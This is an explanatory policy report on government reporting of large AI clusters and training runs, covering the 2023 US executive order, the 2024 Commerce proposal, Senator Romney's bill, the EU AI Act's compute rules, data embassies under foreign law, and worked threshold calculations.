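# Reporting AI Clusters and Training Runs in Extraterritorial Data Zones

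## Compute reporting and data zones under foreign law

Compute reporting rules require companies to tell a government when they assemble a very large set of AI chips or use one to train a very large AI model. "Compute" means computing power. The United States introduced such a requirement by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

An extraterritorial data zone is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, where a foreign state's law governs some or all of the data stored and software run there. The host state is the state where the building stands, and the guest state is the foreign state whose law applies inside. A reporting rule is fairly simple to apply when one government has authority over the building, its operator and the developer training a model there, but in a zone these can fall under different governments.

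### Training runs, clusters and two units

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, chips set these parameters by repeatedly passing data through the model and making small adjustments. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, because most AI training uses floating-point arithmetic, a common way for computers to calculate with fractions.

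Definitions of a training run differ on where it ends. Pre-training, the long first phase, has traditionally used most of the operations. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected material, which by Heim and Koessler's figures usually adds around 1% to the total. That figure dates from 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act includes everything done to improve the model before release.

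FLOP/s, or operations per second, describes how fast hardware can compute, while FLOP describes the total computation in a run. The difference is like that between a pump's rating in litres per minute and the volume in litres of the pool it fills. Ten pumps fill the pool ten times sooner than one, but one small pump can also fill it given enough time.

Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak rate of xAI's Colossus, the world's leading system in March 2025, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so Colossus could do roughly the same work in one second. At its peak rate, Colossus would take about six days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the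 2023 US order began to apply to most models. It would take about a month to complete the largest publicly known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training and hardware. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for other chips.

A reporting duty can apply to any cluster whose capacity exceeds a threshold in FLOP/s, whether or not the cluster is in use. It can also apply to any training run whose total compute exceeds a threshold in FLOP, regardless of the hardware the developer uses.

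A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Definitions differ on how close the chips must be. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Pilz and colleagues count only systems on one contiguous campus. Epoch AI tracks the "AI data center", a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, which may or may not share a network. One data centre can therefore hold several clusters, and on the looser definition one cluster can span several data centres. Pilz and colleagues think that companies may increasingly spread a run over several locations, because it will be hard to supply a single site with enough power.

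A single AI data center can already use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts for the chips and other computing equipment at the largest tracked site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

### Why governments want to be told

A cluster is physical and needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to see. Sastry and colleagues argue that this difference makes compute the most practical thing for a government to monitor.

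A regulator that requires these reports hopes first to get early warning. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a regularity researchers describe with "scaling laws", and a developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it. A regulator can therefore learn of a model before it exists. Reports of clusters give even earlier warning, because a company builds the hardware before it plans the run in detail. Sastry and colleagues suggest combining such information with trends in chips and algorithms to forecast which companies and states will matter in a few years, and what they will be able to build.

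Governments also want to know who could train which models. Public information gives a rough answer, since the largest chip buyers are well known, but a cluster's owner is often not its user because most AI development takes place on rented chips. Epoch AI therefore lists owners and users separately. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. An operator's report shows how much capacity there is, but to learn who is training on it, a regulator needs either the operator's customer records or a report from the developer.

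Reports also give inspectors declared figures to check. Sastry and colleagues think that trustworthy reports, combined with outside audits, could eventually assure a regulator that nobody is building an excessively risky system. After an incident, the same records would help officials find the provider whose machines run the model, shut the model down and trace whoever deployed it. The records could also reduce suspicion between states. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles pushed the United States to build more of its own, though they acknowledge that openness can also speed up a race in some cases.

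A report that shows who has how much compute, and what they plan to do with it, is valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, as Sastry and colleagues warn. This is an information security problem even within one country, and in a zone it is also a diplomatic one, because the host and the guest may be rivals in AI and each may want to limit what the other learns.

The main doubt about this approach is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Some very large models are harmless, and some small ones, for instance in biology, may be dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which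 gives it much of the large model's ability with little compute, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which improves its performance without adding to its training compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but argue that it should serve as a first filter. It is easy to measure, available early and open to outside checks, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. They think regulators should use a compute threshold to choose which companies to examine, then rely on other evidence to decide what those companies must do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, describes a similar position emerging in the literature, that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but inadequate as a whole regime.

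That answer seems right for a duty to report, which burdens a company little if its model turns out to be harmless. It works less well for the models that a filter misses. A training threshold weakens directly as models gain more of their ability during use rather than training, but a capacity threshold counts a cluster whether its chips train models or serve them to customers. Reports of clusters may therefore stay useful longer than reports of runs, although better algorithms make both less useful.

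### Territory and nationality

A state that wants to require a report needs authority over whoever must file it. International law recognises several grounds for such authority, and states rely mainly on two, territory and nationality. A state may make rules for what happens on its land, whoever does it, which is why a French visitor to Japan must drive on the left. It may also make rules for its own people and companies wherever they are, which is why the United States can tax its citizens who live abroad.

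A company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, though some states use the place where it is managed. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is normally a foreign company, even if its parent owns every share. A developer that trains models through such a subsidiary may fall outside a rule written for domestic companies, unless the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries.

Jurisdiction is straightforward for most of the world's large clusters. An American company that trains a model in Indiana is under American authority by both territory and nationality. If it trains the model abroad, the United States has authority only by nationality. A state may order its own company to report on a cluster in another country, but it may not send an inspector there without that country's consent, a principle that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case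 of 1927. A state can therefore seldom check a report on the basis of nationality alone.

A data zone remains the territory of the host state, just as an embassy remains the territory of the receiving state, which has promised not to enter it. The host of a zone makes a similar promise when it agrees, by treaty or in its own legislation, that another state's law will govern inside. How much authority the host gives up depends on the wording. The guest state's authority in the zone therefore comes from the host's consent. The companies operating there may be nationals of neither state.

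Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham takes a more expansive view in an abstract that appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa argues that a well-designed combination of international law and technology lets a state exercise sovereignty effectively abroad, whereas scholars and policymakers assume it can do so only at home. Estonia provides the leading example.

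### From state records to training runs

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later looked for a place abroad to keep the data that the state could not function without (Nighat, *Data embassies*, 2026). On 20 June 2017 the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for Estonia to keep such data in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government. The OECD calls this the world's first data embassy. An e-Estonia fact sheet (2020) lists ten datasets for regular backup, including the court system's files and the land, business and population registers.

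Estonia made a separate agreement with Luxembourg because nobody knew whether a court would apply the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, to servers. Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out, Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The agreement gives the data centre many of an embassy's protections, but the Luxembourg government explains in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) that the centre is not legally an embassy.

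Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021. Other states saw hosting as a business. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a draft in 2025. Nighat argues that data embassies have turned from a defensive tool for threatened countries into a commercial product. Private companies are selling them too. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes how the Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate G42 hopes to fill its planned data centres with foreign states' data.

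A zone for AI training uses the same legal device for a different activity. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) separates storage, or "data at rest", from compute, or "data in use". A backup store holds copies of the guest state's existing records, and the chief dangers are that someone destroys or reads them. The host has little reason to ask what is on the disks, and its promise to stay out serves everyone. A training run, however, produces a new model that may affect people in the host state or in countries outside the agreement, and the developer is likely to be a private company renting from a private operator. The same promise then shields the activity that compute reporting is meant to reveal.

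Enterprise's *How it works* reports that India and the United Arab Emirates are exploring mutual data embassies within a partnership that targets 8 exaflops of compute (8 × 10^18 FLOP/s) and 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity. The power target is more than six times what Colossus needed in March 2025, but the compute target is about 4% of what Colossus could do then, if both sources count operations in the same number format. The power target therefore leaves room for clusters far larger than the compute target suggests.

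Stargate UAE shows that the grounds for authority over a site can point to different states even without a data zone. The site is in the Emirates and belongs to G42, an Emirati company, but its user is OpenAI, an American developer. Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that the site would have the computing power of 250,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by December 2026 and two million by the start of 2028. If the Emirates agreed to place part of such a site under Indian law, and an American company rented it for a run of 10^27 FLOP, three states would have grounds for authority. India's would be its law, the Emirates' its territory, and the United States' the company's nationality. This leaves open which of them should be told about the run.

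## The US reporting thresholds of 2023 and 2024, clause by clause

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 contains the reporting clauses. An executive order instructs officials, so section 4.2 placed no duty on companies by itself. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Commerce sent a survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but President Trump revoked the order before Commerce finished the rule.

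### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2(a) provided for one duty on developers and another on whoever held the hardware. The first applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to be good at them. One example was helping non-experts make biological weapons. The company was to keep the government informed of its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how it protected both, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

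The hardware duty applied to more parties and required less information. Any company, other organisation or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" was to report its existence, location and total computing power. The clause does not mention customers or workloads, so an operator's report alone would not have shown who was training on the chips.

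Neither duty is limited by nationality or place. On its own, "companies" could mean any company in the world, so Commerce had to decide which companies were covered when it drafted its rule.

Commerce was also to define the technical conditions that would trigger a report, and section 4.2(b) set interim conditions until it did. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Because the interim thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them, on a literal reading a biological model with too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model would still have counted.

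The test for a cluster has more parts:

- The machines stand together in a single data centre.
- Data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them "transitively". If machine A has a link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster, even with no direct link between A and C.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI is 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. This is the rated peak of the chips.

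Colossus had twice the capacity needed in March 2025.

Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services for a large training run. Providers would also have had to stop foreign resellers from offering their services if the resellers did not pass on the same information about their own customers. The interim test was narrower here, because a run had to exceed 10^26 operations and also take place on a cluster that met the order's definition. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness for war and emergencies, while section 4.2(c) relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015. Under section 4.2(c), the US government could have learned of a foreign developer's run in a data zone abroad from the developer's American cloud provider, even if the developer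 itself had no duty to report.

### What the 2024 proposal changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and defence-industry surveys for the Commerce Department, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the survey as a pilot. Such a survey reaches only companies that officials already know about, whereas the permanent rule would have required companies to come forward themselves.

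The bureau published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but changed much of the wording around them.

For clusters, the proposed rule raised the link speed threshold from the order's 100 Gbit/s to 300 Gbit/s. Neither text makes clear whether this is the speed of each link or the combined speed of all the links on a server. NVIDIA's standard A100 servers connect each chip to the wider network at 200 Gbit/s, and its H100 servers do so at 400 Gbit/s. If the threshold applies to each link, a large A100 cluster would have met the order's test but not the proposed one. If it applies to the combined speed, both generations easily meet both thresholds.

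The bureau also dropped the wording on co-location, so the machines no longer had to be in a single data centre. It is unclear how far this change went, because the notice contains two versions of the test. The bureau describes machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s in the preamble, which explains the proposal and asks for comments, but uses "data center networking" in the operative text, which would have become law. An operator could argue that a long-distance cable between two campuses is not data centre networking, which would matter a great deal for capacity split between a zone and domestic sites.

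The proposal also measured capacity "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and NVIDIA advertises peak speeds twice as high for models arranged to exploit this. The order did not specify which figure to use. A cluster advertised at 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second with sparsity has 7.5 × 10^19 without it, which is below the proposed threshold.

The order's training threshold applied to a model, while the proposed one applied to a "training run". Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and, some months later, trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The model has then used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and crosses the order's threshold, but neither run crosses the proposed one unless the two count together. The bureau defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and included fine-tuning as well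 as pre-training. This could mean that the whole sequence is a single process or that each stage is a separate one. The proposal had no rule for when to add stages together, and this gap matters more now that developers use large amounts of compute after pre-training. On the other hand, the proposed wording would have covered a run that the developer abandoned after more than 10^26 operations, even if it produced no usable model.

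The bureau dropped the lower threshold for biological models from the operative text because it meant to cover those models in a separate survey. The preamble refers to large runs of dual-use foundation models, but the operative text covers "any" run above 10^26 operations, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by arguing that its model was harmless.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the notice, all well-resourced technology companies. It noted that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The estimate of who would report is now out of date, since training Grok 4 took about five times the threshold amount of compute.

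### Notices, questions and deadlines

A company above either threshold would have had to email the bureau every quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The notice would have identified reportable activities in the quarter and any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

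The six-month look-ahead gives early warning only of plans that exist on a notice date. If a developer decides in March to start a run on 1 September, it must report the run in the April notice, which covers plans up to 15 October, so the bureau learns of the run four and a half months ahead. If the developer decides on 20 April to start in May, the run first appears in the July notice. Colossus could in theory finish a run at the threshold in under a week, so such a run might be long over by July. The proposal also set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions, and the company's 30 days to answer began only when it received them.

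The questions had to cover training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, red-teaming results, and other matters of safety or national security. This list closely follows the order's duty on developers, but it omits the location and computing power of a cluster, which the order specifically required. The bureau would probably have asked for these anyway, since the preamble repeats the requirement and the bureau was free to ask more. But an operator could apparently have sent a valid first notice without saying which country its new cluster was in. The law firm Steptoe likewise read the proposal as allowing a fairly general notice in no standard format.

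### Who was a "covered U.S. person"

The proposal placed the reporting duty on "covered U.S. persons". The definition includes US citizens and permanent residents, any entity organised under the law of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches", and any individual located in the United States. The operative text does not limit where a cluster is located or a training run takes place. An American company would therefore have had to report its own cluster in a foreign data zone just as it would a domestic one.

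The definition names foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. A branch is an office of the same legal company, so a Delaware company that runs a cluster from its Abu Dhabi office is still a Delaware company. If it sets up an Emirati subsidiary to hold the cluster, the holder is a foreign company. Steptoe inferred that subsidiaries were not covered, which seems the better reading, since the drafters thought about foreign operations and named only branches.

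The gap may be smaller in practice. If engineers in California design and direct a run on the subsidiary's chips, the American parent is arguably conducting the run itself and must report it. An American citizen who works for the subsidiary is also a covered person, although it would be odd to say that one employee "conducts" a training run. The gap is clearest for the duty to report hardware, where the subsidiary alone buys and holds the chips. But the proposal does not define "come into possession" of a cluster, so a parent or tenant with full control of the machines might count as possessing it.

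The proposal appears to leave out foreign companies located in the United States. Steptoe lists entities located in the country among those covered, but the bureau wrote "any person (individual) located in the United States". On that reading, a foreign company operating a cluster in Texas would have owed a report if it used a Texan subsidiary but not if it used a branch. The proposal also defines the United States as the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. This definition excludes zones abroad under American law, so working in one would not have made a foreign national a covered person.

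### The Defense Production Act and confidentiality

The Act allows the President to obtain information from "any person" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Earlier orders had delegated this power to the bureau. The bureau justified using it on AI by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software already relied on AI models. The government therefore needed to know, it said, whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use, how reliable and secure those models were, and what an adversary might do with similar ones.

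This reasoning helps explain why the proposal covered only US persons. A foreign developer in an overseas zone is not part of the American industrial base, even if its model is as dangerous as any American one. The basis also limited the bureau's powers. Steptoe points out that the bureau could collect information but could not order a company to take any particular measure.

Section 705 of the Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing what companies submit, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This protects trade secrets and would have made companies more willing to answer fully. In a data zone, it would also have prevented the US government from routinely passing a report to the other government involved. An American company with a cluster in an Emirati zone, for example, might have reported it fully to the bureau without the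 Emirati government learning any of the details.

### Senator Romney's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, reuses the order's numbers within a much stronger system of control. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

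| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total and accessible to US users |
| Biological models | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey | No lower threshold |
| Capacity threshold | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity | 10^20 operations per second |
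| Machines must share a site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Apparently none |
| Who reports a cluster | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it | A covered U.S. person who acquires, develops or comes into possession of it | Its owner |
| Required content of a cluster report | Existence, location, total computing power | The activity, then answers to questions | Location, owner's name |

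The bill roughly reversed the bureau's approach, which had kept the network test and dropped co-location. Its "covered data center" is a set of co-located machines with the required capacity, "including" those connected at over 100 Gbit/s. The word "including" makes the fast network an example rather than a condition, so a building full of separate servers that could never work on one training run might count. This is a poor definition of a cluster, but an outsider could check it more easily than the bureau's, because a building is easier to see than the cables inside it.

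The bill would have required little information in the owner's report, not even the computing power that the order required. It places the duty on "any person" who owns a covered data centre and does not mention nationality or place. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so they would probably have limited the clause to data centres on American soil. The bill would then not have covered an American-owned cluster in a foreign zone, although the proposed rule did.

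For models, the bill counted the "total quantity" of compute, which avoided the difficulty over separate runs. It covered general-purpose models and those designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work, but only if users in the United States could access them. It would not have covered a model that a developer trained in a zone and offered only in Asia, or one kept for internal use.

Most of the reports required by the bill concern safeguards rather than the existence of a run. A new office in Commerce would have set red-teaming standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have developed or chosen cybersecurity standards. Developers would have reported to the office on how they applied both. Anyone who wanted to release a covered model would have had to notify the office and submit an evaluation. The office could then have taken 90 days to review the model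 and could have prohibited its release. It could have fined a company up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have brought up to ten years in prison. But the bill has no counterpart to the six-month look-ahead, so the office might have learned of a dangerous model only when it was nearly ready for release.

The bill does define a "United States person", again including foreign branches and excluding foreign subsidiaries, but it uses the term to decide who counts as a foreign customer. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, record where they would use the product, and report how they carried out these checks. An American developer's Emirati subsidiary would probably have owed no report under the bureau's proposal, but under the bill it would have been a foreign customer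 whom its suppliers had to check.

### Revocation and the fate of the proposed rule

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The new order also required two White House officials to review everything the government had done under the orders it revoked and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. It did not withdraw the proposed rule, which would have no legal force until Commerce made it final.

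The proposal then remained pending for at least some months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the bureau's list of planned rules for spring 2025, which includes the AI reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage". This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, because the entry lacks the asterisk that marks new items and was probably carried over from an earlier list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *tariffs trade remedies export controls among rules on doc docket* (2026), a summary of Commerce's plans, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect trade, however, so the omission proves little. There is no public sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal, and the proposal is best regarded as dormant.

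Commerce could in principle revive the 2024 proposal. The notice cites the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates the Act's powers, and Executive Order 14110, and only Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The emergency behind the cloud clause also remains in effect, as President Trump told Congress in March 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). But federal policy has since moved away from mandatory reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an approach that relies largely on voluntary cooperation, including voluntary reviews of new models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

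## Calculating whether a cluster or training run crosses a threshold

The US thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters and 10^26 FLOP for training runs are still convenient for worked examples, since the arithmetic is the same for any other threshold. Calculating a cluster's capacity requires only the number of chips and their rated speed. Calculating the compute used in a training run also requires the length of the run and the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice.

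### Capacity and precision

A cluster's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for its H100 chip at 16-bit precision, but that figure assumes sparsity. The "dense" rate, without sparsity, is half that, about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14). At the dense rate, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second.

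Precision is how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so about 50,500 H100s reach the threshold at 8-bit.

| Chip and precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
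| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,400 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,200 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 11,100 |

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's next generation, and chips shipped in 2026 are faster still on average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each. If that ratio holds at both precisions, a cluster needs about 40,000 of these TPUs to reach the threshold at 16-bit and 20,000 at 8-bit.

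Neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 proposal specified a precision. A company with 60,000 H100s has a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8-bit, which is above it. The company could have used the 16-bit figure to argue that it did not have to report. An official would have had the better case for using the 8-bit figure, because both texts refer to a theoretical maximum and include integer operations, which suggests using the fastest rate available. But the maximum is for AI training, so an operator could object to counting a format that developers use mainly to run finished models. That objection is weak for 8-bit precision, which developers already use to train large models, and stronger for 4-bit.

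Chips perform more operations per second at lower precision, so US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so it scores about 15,800 either way.

In the most common step in AI training, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2024 proposal's notice in the Federal Register counts this as two operations, as chip makers do. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

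### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method calculates compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, or average share of peak speed achieved.

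Large training runs often achieve a utilisation of around 40%. At that level, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^19 operations each second and reaches the training threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster half the size is well below the capacity threshold but can still cross the training threshold in about 58 days.

Much smaller clusters can do the same if they train for longer. Over a year at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP requires only about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 8% of the capacity threshold, or about 8,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A year is a reasonable upper limit on the length of a run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions.

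The largest clusters are at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 47 hours.

The Commission's other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. In a dense language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). Training compute for such a model is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

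Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. If a model has one trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, setting P to one trillion overstates its training compute twentyfold.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and other professional work, applies the hardware method to each stage of training. The longest stage for the larger model ran on 128 B200s for just under 12 days. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 85% utilisation, that stage used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and all the stages together used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

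Utilisation in that project ranged from about 35% in one reinforcement learning stage to 85% in the longest stage. Assuming 30% throughout would have cut the total by more than half. The 85% figure is surprisingly high for a share of peak speed. It may instead be the share of time the chips were busy, which monitoring software often reports as "GPU utilisation", although a busy chip can run far below its peak speed. The Commission uses the same phrase without saying which of the two measures it means.

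### Converting to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 101,000 of them draw about 71 megawatts. A site housing them needs more power for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site at about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or 1.57 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, 10^20 FLOP/s needs about 159 megawatts at 16-bit precision and 79 megawatts at 8-bit. Colossus had a similar ratio in March 2025, when it needed about 300 megawatts for 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 150 megawatts per 10^20 FLOP/s.

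A 100-megawatt site would have about 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at New Carlisle's ratio. It would fall below the US capacity threshold but could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days.

The conversion between megawatts and FLOP/s changes as chips improve. New Carlisle leads Epoch AI's ranking by electric power, but Colossus 2 has more than twice its computing power. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the 100-megawatt site would exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Each year, therefore, operators can run more computing power under a threshold in megawatts before they must report, and a threshold in FLOP/s applies to smaller buildings.

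A training run's energy use scales with its compute, just as a cluster's power draw scales with its capacity. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to capacity and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 110 gigawatt-hours, whether a large cluster completes it in one month or a smaller one in two.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, while the US proposal counted only the compute used in learning from data.

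| Computation | European Commission | 2024 US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, though possibly as separate runs |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Need not count if only people learn from them | A run above 10^26 is reportable even if it fails |
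| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model imitates | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Reusing an existing model's parameters | Their training compute counts | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Need not count | Apparently outside the definition |

Reinforcement learning can account for much of the total compute. In the *Thomson* project, it took about 44% of the compute that the developer itself used, including the compute for running another model to score the attempts.

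Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can matter even more. Suppose a model writes 100 samples of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so generation uses 200 units of compute and training uses 60. The Commission counts all 260. Under the US proposal, a developer could have argued that writing the samples was preparation rather than learning, and counted only the 60 units used for training.

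It is less clear whether failed work counts. If a cluster crashes and the developer resumes from an earlier saved copy, the work done since that copy adds nothing to the finished model. The Commission's general rule seems to exclude this work, but the hardware formula includes it unless the developer deducts the lost time.

The *Thomson* total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP does not include the training of the model the developer started from, another organisation's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The Commission says to include the compute behind existing parameters that a developer uses as a starting point. *Thomson*'s conclusion that its models fall well below 10^25 FLOP therefore holds only if the starting model did too. Even if it did not, the developer may avoid the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that companies modifying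 another organisation's model take on these duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The US proposal had no stated margin.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

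Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that may have. The list runs only to mid-2025. Epoch estimates that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 has since exceeded 10^26 as well.

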